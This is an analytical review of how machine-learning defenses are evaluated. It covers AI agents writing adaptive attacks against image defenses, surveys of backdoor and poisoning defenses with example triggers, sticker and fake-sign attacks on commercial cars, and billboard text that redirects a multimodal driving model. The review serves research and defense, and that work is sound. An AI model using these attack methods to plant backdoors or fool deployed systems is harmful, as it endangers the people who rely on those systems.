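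The researchers behind Sabre told Carlini that they intended the defense to resist only the attacks considered in their paper. Such a defense would do little to protect a product, since attackers can read the paper before choosing an attack. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen defenses they broke, so the defense papers probably misled readers rather than harmed users.

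### Attacks written by AI systems

Testing a defense properly takes skilled work, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could do it comprehensively. Their example was AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks every time. An AI agent can instead read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents did this on 75 implementations of image defenses. Of these, 51 came from code that accompanied research papers, and 24 came from a self-study course that rewrote known defenses to make them easy to analyze. The agent had to alter 1,000 images within the usual limits, and it succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

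In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defenses but 13% of those from research code. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published that July, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course defenses and 30% of the research ones, and several agents together broke 87% and 37%.

Much of the difficulty was getting old research code to work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model on research code in March, got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a form it could attack. It obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When an agent had a gradient that didn't help the attack, it never found the right fix. The agents of early 2025 were therefore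 weakest at the step where many human evaluators had failed. Giving them a published paper that explained how to break the defense made no significant difference.

Carlini and colleagues put the cost of an attempt at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At the highest price, attacking all 75 defenses would cost about $280. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to publish a defense without trying an adaptive attack, especially for researchers whose code is already running. A real attacker can make the same attempt for the same price.

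AI can also help reviewers spot a failed test. Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot of the Sabre paper and a checklist for evaluating defenses, and GPT-4 identified both impossible results. The Sabre team objected that language models make factual errors and shouldn't judge research. Carlini had checked the answers, but he had also told the model which figure or paragraph to look at, so its task was easier than reviewing a whole paper.

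A successful AI attack gives strong evidence against the code it attacked. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings, so a success on their benchmark does not settle whether the original method works. Failure tells an evaluator much less. Suppose they think a new defense has a 90% chance of being breakable, and the agents can break 37% of breakable defenses. If the agents fail, the chance that the defense is breakable falls only to

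(0.9 × 0.63) / (0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1) ≈ 85%

An evaluator who stops there has saved the cost of a human expert but learned very little about the defense.

The 2025 figures probably understate what AI systems can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), for example, AI agents devised new white-box algorithms for attacking language models, and these beat the best earlier algorithms on standard tests. Better agents would make a failed attack more informative. If they could break 80% of breakable image defenses, a failure would lower the evaluator's estimate of the probability that a defense is breakable from 90% to about 64%.

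## How often backdoor defenses are tested against an informed attacker

Researchers who re-test image defenses choose which ones to attack, so their work can't show how many defense papers lack a serious test. Finding that out requires reading every paper in a defined group, which Abad and colleagues did for backdoors in a November 2025 survey. They examined 183 papers that propose backdoor defenses and found that about 58% consider an adaptive attacker.

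An attacker might plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small yellow square to a few hundred training pictures and labeling them all "truck". The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but labels anything with the square a truck. Some defenses look for poisoned pictures by checking the model's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, where these pictures often stand out. An attacker who knows about this check can design a trigger that leaves the features looking normal. One published attack, Adap-Blend, does this with a trigger that people can see in the picture. A defense that detects every picture with the yellow square might therefore still miss pictures poisoned by Adap-Blend.

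### What the 58% includes

Abad and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on computer security and five on AI. The number of papers grew from one in 2018 to about fifty a year in 2023 and 2024. For each paper, they recorded the datasets, models and attacks used in the tests, the share of poisoned data, the measures reported, and whether the paper considered an adaptive attacker. About 106 papers considered one and 77 did not.

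About 55% of the backdoor defense papers at AI conferences tested against an adaptive attacker, compared with 67% at security conferences. Security researchers may well be stricter about this, but only about 49 of the papers came from security conferences. If six fewer of those had included the test, the gap would disappear.

Abad and colleagues write in the survey's introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses this way, which contradicts their own count. Their appendix is closer to the count, stating only that the community does not always follow the advice to use an adaptive attacker. The introduction and the count would be consistent if the introduction meant thorough tests and the count included weaker ones, but Abad and colleagues don't draw that distinction. The appendix explains how they sorted neural networks into families but gives no rule for deciding whether a paper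 considered an adaptive attacker. A paper might qualify by designing a new attack, running an existing attack that someone else called adaptive, or perhaps just discussing the problem.

These are very different tests. Athalye and colleagues would accept only the newly designed attack. If the defense then changed, they would want another new attack. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) adds to the ambiguity by using "adaptive" more broadly than the field usually does, to include tuning an attack against a system whose workings the attacker can't see.

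The 58% figure therefore probably overstates the share of defenses that faced a good adaptive attack. Most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already undergone some kind of adaptive test. If half of the 106 backdoor papers contain similarly flawed tests, fewer than 30% of the 183 defenses have had a sound test. Abad and colleagues themselves caution that considering an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defense works.

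The survey may also make the field look more rigorous than it is, because it leaves out journals and smaller conferences, where reviewers may ask for less testing. It pools eight years of papers, so practice in 2025 could be better or worse than the average.

### Old attacks and small pictures

In most of the tests, the attacker chooses both the content and the labels of the poisoned pictures, as someone who supplies a finished dataset could. Someone who posts pictures online for others to collect and label doesn't choose the labels, and has to use a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned picture keeps its correct label. To make the model output "truck", this attacker can poison only pictures of trucks.

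Each class in CIFAR-100 makes up 1% of the training pictures, so a clean-label attacker with one target class can poison at most 1% of the data. The most common poisoning rates in the papers are 1% and 5%, and this attacker can't reach 5%. About 10% of the papers tested a rate of 20%, and about 5% tested 0.5%. Abad and colleagues describe the choice of rates as often arbitrary, and few papers seem to have based theirs on how much data a real attacker could poison.

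These habits give the attacker more power than many real attackers have, but other habits make the attacker weaker. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier, and the top two, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017. BadNets adds a patch like the yellow square, and Blended lays a faint second image over the whole picture. Triggers are usually visible, and only 9 of the 183 papers measured how stealthy their attacks were. An attack can also be stealthy in one respect and obvious in another. WaNet, which bends the picture slightly, is hard for people to see but leaves traces in the model's features, so a defense that catches it might still miss Adap-Blend.

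The test images are usually easy too. About 73% of the papers use MNIST's handwritten digits or CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. According to the survey's conclusion, these papers use only these datasets, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers test on three. Either way, a reader who wants to protect a model trained on large photographs will find few relevant results.

### What happened on harder datasets

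Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests of 15 defenses against five attacks, using four kinds of neural network and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data, and also ran each defense on clean data. Nearly 2,800 runs finished, taking more than 170 days of computing time.

A backdoor defense has to remove the hidden behavior and leave the model useful. NAD, a defense that retrains a suspect model to erase the trigger, did both on MNIST, keeping accuracy between about 92% and 99% and cutting attack success to between 10% and 18%. This table shows how NAD and three other defenses performed on the harder datasets when 1% of the training data was poisoned. The figures are averages over attacks and networks, excluding failed runs.

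| Defense | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Attack success, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Metasift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| BadExpert | 73.9% | 82.1% | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |

Without an attack or a defense, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet. NAD reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. BadExpert kept the models accurate but failed to stop most attacks. Metasift, which picks out training images it classifies as clean, was the only one of the 15 defenses that worked well on ImageNet, but it reduced the CIFAR-100 models' accuracy on clean data to 12.6% even when nobody had poisoned them.

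A team that chose NAD after seeing its MNIST results and then applied it to large photographs would have ended up with a model that failed on ordinary pictures. The team would probably notice this before releasing a product. A defense like BadExpert is more dangerous in this respect, because the model keeps working normally and only an attack would reveal the problem.

The experiments may understate how well some defenses work, because Abad and colleagues used the default settings in each defense's published code and acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several results. But the tests were also too easy, because none of the five attacks was designed against the defense it faced. Two of the five attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet even without a defense, so the ImageNet results rest mainly on BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Most of the defenses failed on ImageNet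 against attacks that had been public for years.

### Why twelve broken defenses out of twelve is not a failure rate

Re-tests by outsiders give much more dramatic figures than this survey. For example, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes attacks on twelve defenses for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero. These results do not by themselves show that nearly all such defenses fail.

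Suppose attackers can break 60 of a field's 100 defenses. A team that picked twelve at random would have only a 0.2% chance of breaking them all (0.6¹²). But an experienced team can often tell from a paper that its test was weak. If the team picks only defenses it can break, it will break all twelve, whether 60 or only 20 of the 100 are breakable.

Breaking twelve out of twelve defenses would be strong evidence that most defenses are breakable if the twelve had been chosen at random. If 78% of all defenses were breakable, all twelve defenses in a random sample would break about 5% of the time, so this result would suggest that the true share is higher. The calculation doesn't apply when the people who break the defenses also choose them.

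Publication adds to the problem because a team that fails to break a defense has little to write about. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by reporting on every defense they selected, but their sample still depended on which defenses they chose.

Selection bias could also make the field look better than it is. A team may choose famous defenses, or those with the best reported results, because breaking them attracts more attention, and these defenses may be stronger than average. The nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined are closer to a fair sample, because all of them came from one conference and made the same kind of claim. Attacks broke seven of the nine, which is a bad result but less complete than thirteen out of thirteen.

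A re-test shows whether a particular defense works, which is what someone about to install it needs to know. If nobody has re-tested a defense, the survey's count is a better guide to how much testing to expect.

### Counts in other areas

The nearest equivalent is *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 50 papers on defending federated learning against poisoning. In federated learning, many devices or organizations train a shared model without handing over their data. About 40% of the papers tested their defenses with simple attacks, such as sending random noise or training on swapped labels, although earlier work had shown that these do little damage even when the attacker is otherwise powerful. About 30% relied on MNIST. Around half gave every device the same mix of data, which makes malicious contributions easier to resist.

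Khan and colleagues counted papers whose attacks were known to be weak. The other 60% did not necessarily use adaptive attacks, because a strong published attack can still be static. This count therefore measures a different failing from the backdoor survey's 42% without an adaptive attacker, although the figures are similar.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 30 papers that use machine learning for security tasks, six of them on malware detection. More than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate, typically because it didn't adequately cover attacks on the learning system itself. These papers propose detectors rather than defenses for models, so this figure can't be used as the malware equivalent of the 58%.

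Its method would have made the backdoor count easier to interpret. Two reviewers read each paper separately and classified every problem as present, partly present, absent, or unclear from the text. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements, and the reviewers gave the original researchers the benefit of the doubt. The reviewers' first judgments agreed closely, scoring 0.832 on a scale where anything above 0.8 counts as reliable. Similar categories for backdoor defenses could have separated papers that built an attack against their own defense from papers that only discussed one.

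Another approach is to record exactly what each paper assumes about the attacker. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) lists, for each malware defense, how much the attacker knows about the training data, the detector's features, the learning algorithm and the defense. A reader can then see, for example, that an attacker has the detector's training data but doesn't know about the defense.

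The evidence on privacy defenses also comes from selected cases. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) re-examined five defenses meant to stop an attacker from learning whether a particular record was in the training data. The original tests underestimated the leak by about a factor of ten. They used weak attacks and did not measure the risk to the most exposed people, which an average over everyone can hide.

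Claims about how language model defenses are tested are mostly impressions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) says that most tests use a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* also describes this as common practice, and says it is worse than what image researchers did a decade ago. Both may be right, but neither gives a percentage to compare with the 58%.

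### Why so many papers leave the test out

Computing time is the easiest explanation to check. Abad and colleagues used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer, but they were comparing 15 defenses across thousands of runs, and a completed run took about an hour and a half on average. The developers of a new defense need to attack only that defense. An adaptive backdoor attack takes more computing time than an attack on a finished classifier, because the attacker may have to train a new model each time the trigger changes. Even so, twenty attempts of average length would take about 30 hours of computing.

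Designing the attack takes skill and used to be the larger expense, but AI systems now do part of that work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes an AI agent that revised its own attacks over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defense setups.

Papers also leave out information that would take almost no effort to report. Only about 5% of the backdoor papers report how long the defense takes to run, which any computer can record. Fewer than half report the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and most don't discuss what the defense does to a model without a backdoor. This is probably because reviewers don't ask for the figures and researchers have little reason to volunteer them.

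*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that incentives favor attacks, which outnumber defenses in the literature. An attack paper needs to break only one system once, possibly under favorable conditions, while a defense has to hold up across many models and attackers without making the system much worse, and a later attack can overturn it. On this account, a defense that survives an adaptive attack is much harder to publish than a new attack.

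The survey supports only part of Zhang's argument. Leading conferences accepted 77 papers that did not consider an adaptive attacker, so their reviewers cannot have been insisting on adaptive tests. Zhang is probably right that these tests are hard to pass, but when reviewers don't require them, researchers do better to skip them. A stricter rule would remove that advantage. It would also reduce the number of published defenses, which is the opposite of what Zhang wants, unless conferences became more willing to accept papers that report only partly effective defenses and acknowledge their limits.

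Khan and colleagues put more weight on the lack of guidelines for testing federated learning defenses, and Abad and colleagues make a similar complaint about backdoors. General advice has existed since at least 2019, when Carlini and colleagues wrote that there was no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. *Dos and Don'ts* recommended testing against adaptive attackers the following year. This advice doesn't cover which backdoor triggers to try, how much data to poison or when to stop. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to report. This would make defenses easier to compare, but a fixed list can't include attacks designed against future defenses.

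Even without agreement on datasets or poisoning rates, reviewers could still require every paper to describe the best attack its developers designed against their own defense and how long they spent on it. Weak incentives therefore seem the most important of the three explanations, with missing procedures making it easier for a weak test to pass as a good one.

Outsiders can make up for some of this by re-testing published defenses. In February 2025, Leo Schwinn and colleagues predicted in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that outsiders would seldom do so for language models. Researchers had broken more than 50 earlier defenses, mostly for images. But language models cost more to run and the available attacks were inefficient, so they expected many researchers to lack the resources or the incentive. Yet the same paper described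 academics as having the freedom and incentive to test AI systems rigorously, much like independent hackers who look for security holes. In 2024, Schwinn and Simon Geisler had re-tested a language model defense and reached 100% attack success with three changes to the original attack, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026).

The forecast has been inaccurate so far. The twelve re-tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* appeared within eight months, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports another eight by Zhan and colleagues. The forecast may still hold for less prominent defenses. A few capable teams can re-test a few dozen defenses, but they have little reason to spend time on one that hardly anybody cites. A company that adopts such a defense will often have only the developers' own test to rely on.

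## Traffic sign attacks on research models and on commercial cars

Researchers have tested traffic sign attacks on models they built themselves and on commercial cars. An attack's success rate in the laboratory can be a poor predictor of its success on a commercial car. In the broadest test on commercial cars, published attacks with an average success rate of 51.6% in the laboratory worked in 6.67% of cases.

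### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known experiment comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They trained a classifier on 17 common American road signs, then computed a pattern of black and white stickers that would make it label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". The stickers are far more visible than the pixel changes in most attacks on image classifiers, but they cover only part of the sign and look like graffiti. The researchers had white-box access to the classifier. They optimized the pattern over photographs of the sign taken from various distances and angles and in different light, so that it would work from many viewpoints. They also steered it away from colors that a printer can't reproduce.

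The stickers made the classifier misread the sign from all 15 camera positions in the stationary test. The researchers then drove toward the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car, and the classifier misread 84.8% of the sampled video frames as "Speed Limit 45". The researchers cropped each picture by hand because the classifier could not find a sign in a street scene. With roughly random cropping, the attack's average success rate was 70%.

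Eykholt and colleagues expected a self-driving car to take a majority vote over several frames. If so, an attack that fools the classifier in most frames will probably fool the car. They warned of severe consequences for autonomous driving.

A car needs a detector, a model that locates and labels every object in a scene. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that printed attacks did not disrupt detectors on a moving vehicle because each attack worked only over a small range of distances. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that the stickers also failed to fool two common detectors. By December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) had presented physical objects that did fool detectors, although the changes to the objects were large.

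In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), the sticker researchers Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues also attacked detectors. Outdoors, their stickers hid a stop sign from the YOLO v2 detector in 146 of 230 frames (63.5%). The rate was 18.9% against a second detector, for which they had not designed the stickers. They described the effect on a complete control system as an open question, but again assumed that a car would act on the majority of frames. Others soon reported higher rates on research detectors, up to 92.4% at distances of 1 to 25 meters in *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018).

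### Missed frames and missed stops

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used a simulator to test whether attacks that fool a stop sign detector in most frames (a model-level success) also make the car run the sign (a system-level success). They printed signs from three leading attack methods, filmed them on a real road, and measured how often four detectors recognized each sign at each distance. They then used those detection rates in a simulated car with software for tracking objects, planning and steering. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed. None of the attacks made it run the sign, although the best one had a 71.2% success rate against its detector.

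The attacks failed at the distances that matter for braking. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 meters to stop. Under one attack designed for the detector YOLO v3, that detector still recognized the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 meters away, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to brake. The outdoor sticker videos from 2018 could not show this because they started only 30 feet (about 9 meters) from the sign.

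The 71.2% figure also reflects how poor the detector was. It is an average over nine distance ranges between 4 and 45 meters, and beyond 20 meters YOLO v2 failed to recognize even an unaltered stop sign. Averaged the same way, the unaltered sign has an "attack success rate" of 66.4%. Between 15 and 20 meters, the detector recognized the attacked sign more often than the unaltered one (34.6% vs. 31.3%). Eykholt and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2017 by counting only viewpoints from which the classifier recognized the unaltered sign.

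Wang and colleagues then designed an attack against the whole car. It accounted for how large the sign appears at each distance and where the car has to start braking, and it raised the rate of stop sign violations by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed because nobody had designed them against the complete system. A static test with those attacks would have made this simulated car look safe, much as static tests made many image defenses look safe.

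Some researchers still test signs only at close range. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports close to 80% success with white-box access, using altered signs printed on A4 paper and photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 meters away. An A4 sheet is 21 centimeters wide and an American stop sign about 76, so 1.5 meters from the printed sign corresponds to roughly 5 meters from a full-size one, where a car at 30 mph could no longer stop in time.

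### Four commercial cars

In early 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, presented tests on four vehicle models from top-selling brands, which they did not name. They tried three representative attack designs from earlier research, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Some attacks hid a real sign, and others made the car recognize a sign that wasn't there. All were transfer attacks, built on public models.

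Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, including all those with speed limit signs. The other two, both with stop signs, worked every time.

The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% is between two different measures. The original papers mostly counted video frames in which a research model made a mistake, while the car tests counted combinations in which a commercial system made one. An attack that fools a detector in half of all frames may therefore always fool one car and never fool another, and the owner of the first car faces a 100% success rate whatever the average across other cars.

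UC Irvine's press release (2025) said that stickers on stop or speed limit signs "can confuse self-driving vehicles" and that an attacker needs little more than a computer with a graphics card and a color printer. This is true of the stop sign attacks that worked, but the release did not mention that every attack on speed limit signs had failed, as had most of the stop sign attacks. It also quoted a member of the team on the number of rides that Waymo's driverless taxis provide, although the researchers had tested consumer cars.

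### Why memory makes fake signs easier

The Irvine team traced many of the failures to a likely cause, a common feature of commercial systems that the team calls spatial memorization. Once the car has recognized a sign, it remembers the sign until it has passed the sign's location, even if later frames don't show it. An attacker hiding a real sign must therefore succeed every time the car checks for signs, while one using a fake sign has to succeed only once.

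Suppose a car checks for a sign ten times as it approaches, and an attack fools each check independently with probability p. The chance of hiding a real sign from all ten checks is p¹⁰. The chance that the car accepts a fake sign at least once is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, and the same formula applies to ten independent attempts to attack a chatbot.

| Success at each check | Real sign stays hidden | Fake sign gets recognized |
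|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 34.9% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | nearly 0% | 65.1% |

The same 90% attack thus succeeds about a third of the time at hiding a sign and almost always at faking one. Real checks aren't independent, because consecutive frames look alike. If all ten checks always gave the same result, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. With partial dependence, the success rates fall between these extremes, so hiding a sign is still harder than faking one.

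An attack that fools the detector in most frames can still fail if the car remembers signs. In the 2018 outdoor test, the detector missed the stickered sign in 146 frames and recognized it in the other 84. A car that took a majority vote across frames would miss the sign, but a car with spatial memory would store it the first time the detector recognized it. Eykholt and colleagues also found that the detector recognized the sign very often once the stickers began to leave the camera's view. By then, a car might have too little room to stop, even if it remembered the sign.

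Wang's team developed new measures of success that include this memory and applied them to published attacks. Hiding attacks did much worse, even when the attacker had white-box access to the detector. The 2023 measurements give an idea of how steep the fall can be. At the four closest distance ranges, the strongest attack hid the sign from YOLO v2 in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8% and 65.4% of frames. If the car checks once in each range, and the checks are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

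0.418 × 0.100 × 0.238 × 0.654 ≈ 0.7%

compared with the 71.2% average. More checks would lower it further.

Wang said in the press release that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". A manufacturer could reduce this risk by requiring several detections before the car accepts a sign, but the car would then respond later to real signs. Papers that report only the share of fooled frames overstate the danger of hiding a sign and understate the danger of faking one.

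### Signs that fooled real cars

Six years earlier, researchers at the automotive technology company Harman had much more success with speed limit signs. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered signs so that a commercial car would read a different number. Without access to the car's model, they designed the changes on their own classifier. On a test track, about 40% of the signs they printed fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap at speeds between 30 and 70 km/h.

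The researchers printed only the most promising signs. They first generated about 1,500 candidates, showed them on a television, photographed them from different angles and ran the pictures through a second classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of usable views, and the researchers picked the final set from these by hand. The 40% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an untested sign would work. It is more useful for judging what a patient attacker could do, since such an attacker can discard failures in private and needs only one sign that works.

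The result also depends on what counts as success. Sometimes the car didn't react to a sign at all, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a failure, though an attacker who wants a speed limit to go unnoticed would count it as a success. In other cases the recognition system froze for about a minute, and they counted that as a success even though the car had not misread the number.

The Irvine results don't contradict this demonstration. Morgulis and colleagues prepared and screened many signs before testing one car, whereas the Irvine team measured how well existing attacks carried over to several cars. Success on one car is weak evidence of success on others. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reported fooling an unnamed 2021 car model with signs developed on a public detector, and called the result potentially "life-threatening". The Irvine team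 could not repeat that success on its four cars.

Newer fake signs transfer better to commercial cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that a detector identifies as a particular road sign but most people do not. They printed the pictures as 60-centimeter-square posters and drove two commercial cars past them, ten times in each test. Between runs, they moved the cars away to clear earlier signs from the cars' memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning in 97% of the runs.

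An ordinary fake stop sign can also fool a car, so the generated posters help an attacker mainly if other people don't notice the trick. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought one of these pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so the disguise was far from perfect.

An experimenter in the back seat judged success by watching the car's displays, so the test shows that the sign recognition systems failed, but not that the cars would have braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs and three earlier kinds of fake sign never did. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognized one of the older signs only within about 15 meters, but the new one from up to 30 meters away. One detection may be enough to put a fake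 sign in a car's memory, but it has to happen early enough to affect the driving.

### What four anonymous models can show

The Irvine tests show that at least one commercial function was vulnerable to a published attack that required no access to the car's software. They also disprove the idea that an attack with a high success rate on public models will work on most cars. Neither conclusion requires a representative sample, since the first needs only one success and the second only a few clear failures.

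The tests can't show what share of cars on the road is vulnerable. If 40% of all car models had a particular weakness, four models drawn at random would all lack it about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The four in the study weren't chosen at random, and the 30 combinations aren't independent, because each car appears in several. The 6.67% average would also have been different if the researchers had tried more attacks on a vulnerable car or fewer on a resistant one.

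Because the car models aren't named, owners and buyers can't find out whether a particular car was among them, and other researchers can't check whether the manufacturer has fixed the problem. However, withholding the names gives manufacturers time to respond and makes the attack harder to copy.

The failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety, since most used designs that others had developed for public models. Someone who owns the target car could use its displays to select signs that work, or design a fake sign that exploits the car's memory. Ma and colleagues fooled two later cars, which suggests that better attacks can make a large difference, although their study also covered only two systems and two types of sign.

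### Newer driving systems

A self-driving car that misses a stop sign may not crash, because it would still sense cross traffic and brake, according to The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked*. A safety estimate therefore has to include the rest of the car and the traffic around it. *AD$^2$* (2026) comes closer to this than most sign studies, although it attacks cameras instead of signs. It tests end-to-end driving systems, in which a learned model handles the whole task from sensors to driving. The tests include other traffic and measure traffic violations and how much of the route the car completes.

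Tests on driving systems built from general-purpose AI models often measure only the model's answer. *PhysPatch* (2025) added a printable pattern to driving scenes to make multimodal models (which handle both images and text) respond as if there were a stop sign. It asked each model to choose the car's next action from five options, including braking and going straight. The attack succeeded 37.4% of the time on GPT-4o. The paper called this a significant threat to the safety of autonomous driving, but no car moved, so the test can't show whether a vehicle would brake or what would happen if it did.

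Attacking some of these models may not require a specially computed pattern. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited a roadside advertisement reading "TURN RIGHT →" into a street scene and told a model to drive ahead, but it produced a command to turn right. In another scene, it produced a command to keep driving despite a "Road Closed" sign. These are individual examples without a success rate, and a complete car might reject either command. Still, they suggest that an attacker could succeed against such a system with ordinary words on a billboard, without access to any model.

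## Poisoning attacks and the share of devices or data the attacker controls

Poisoning changes the model itself, unlike altering a traffic sign, so the attacker has to control part of what the model learns from. Papers usually state that part as a percentage. The percentages usually assumed in federated learning research overstate the risk, because they would often require an attacker to control millions of phones. Researchers understated the risk to language models by assuming that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, when a few hundred documents can be enough.

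### How a phone can poison a shared model

Google uses federated learning, which leaves the training data on people's devices, for next-word prediction in its keyboard app, Gboard. In each round of training, a server picks some of the devices and sends them the current model. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which lists the resulting changes to the weights. The server averages the updates and applies the result:

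new weights = old weights + η × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Here n is the number of devices picked, uₖ is the update from device k, and η controls the size of the step.

The server doesn't see the devices' data, so it can't easily tell whether an update has been manipulated. In data poisoning, the attacker feeds bad data to a device and lets the genuine software compute the update. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the device and sends whatever numbers they like. Averaging alone offers little protection against model poisoning. If 50 devices take part, the server divides each update by 50, but an attacker can cancel that by multiplying their update by 50, and can multiply it by 10²⁰ just as easily.

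A simple defense called norm-bounding limits the length of each update. If an update's L2 norm, ‖u‖, is above a threshold τ, the server multiplies the update by τ/‖u‖. A single device then contributes at most τ/n to the average of n updates.

### A quarter of a billion phones

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) examines research on untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants to make the model less accurate in general. Earlier papers typically assumed the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead take over other people's phones through a popular app, but would have to avoid detection until training ended. The same access would let them steal passwords or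 commit bank fraud.

The convention probably arose partly because earlier studies simulated only 50 to 100 devices, so a single compromised device made up 1% to 2% of the total. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) still follows it in an experiment with one fake device for every five genuine ones.

Fake devices weaken the argument from cost, since a program that imitates a phone may be much cheaper than a phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps such programs out. If the operator can't, an attacker may be able to control a large share of the devices.

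High percentages are also more plausible when organizations train a model together, since two dishonest hospitals out of ten make up 20%. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider model poisoning impractical in this setting, because an outsider would have to break into a professionally run system and stay in it, and a member would have to breach a contract. Their experiments don't test this judgment about motives and security.

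### How robust is "highly robust"?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that only two kinds of attacker are realistic for federated learning on phones. The first poisons data on up to 0.1% of devices once, before training starts, and can't see the model. The second breaks into up to 0.01% of devices, sees the model whenever the server picks one of them, and adjusts the poisoned updates as training proceeds. The second attacker controls fewer devices because breaking into a phone is harder than feeding it bad data.

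They simulated both attackers on three tasks: recognizing handwritten characters (a dataset called FEMNIST), classifying CIFAR-10 pictures, and sorting shoppers by their purchases. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies for a server that simply averages the updates:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
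| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. The data poisoning results mostly support this, but the model poisoning results don't. With model poisoning, one compromised device in 10,000 was enough to lower accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, which means the model made 60% more mistakes. Elsewhere, they call a smaller fall on the same task, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a real product, because a competitor could profit from it.

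The results section is hard to reconcile with the introduction. According to the results section, accuracy on handwritten characters falls from 82.3% by about 2 points under model poisoning and about 5 points under data poisoning. If these figures are correct, plain averaging did better against model poisoning than the table indicates, and worse against data poisoning.

Their measure of accuracy also favors the server. It is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, taken with and without an attack. If the server uses plain averaging, a single compromised device can stop all further learning as soon as the server picks it. If that happens late in training, the model may already have reached a good accuracy, and the measure records that instead of the accuracy after the attack. An operator who notices the damage can go back to an earlier copy of the model, so the measure isn't unreasonable,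 but it depends on someone checking.

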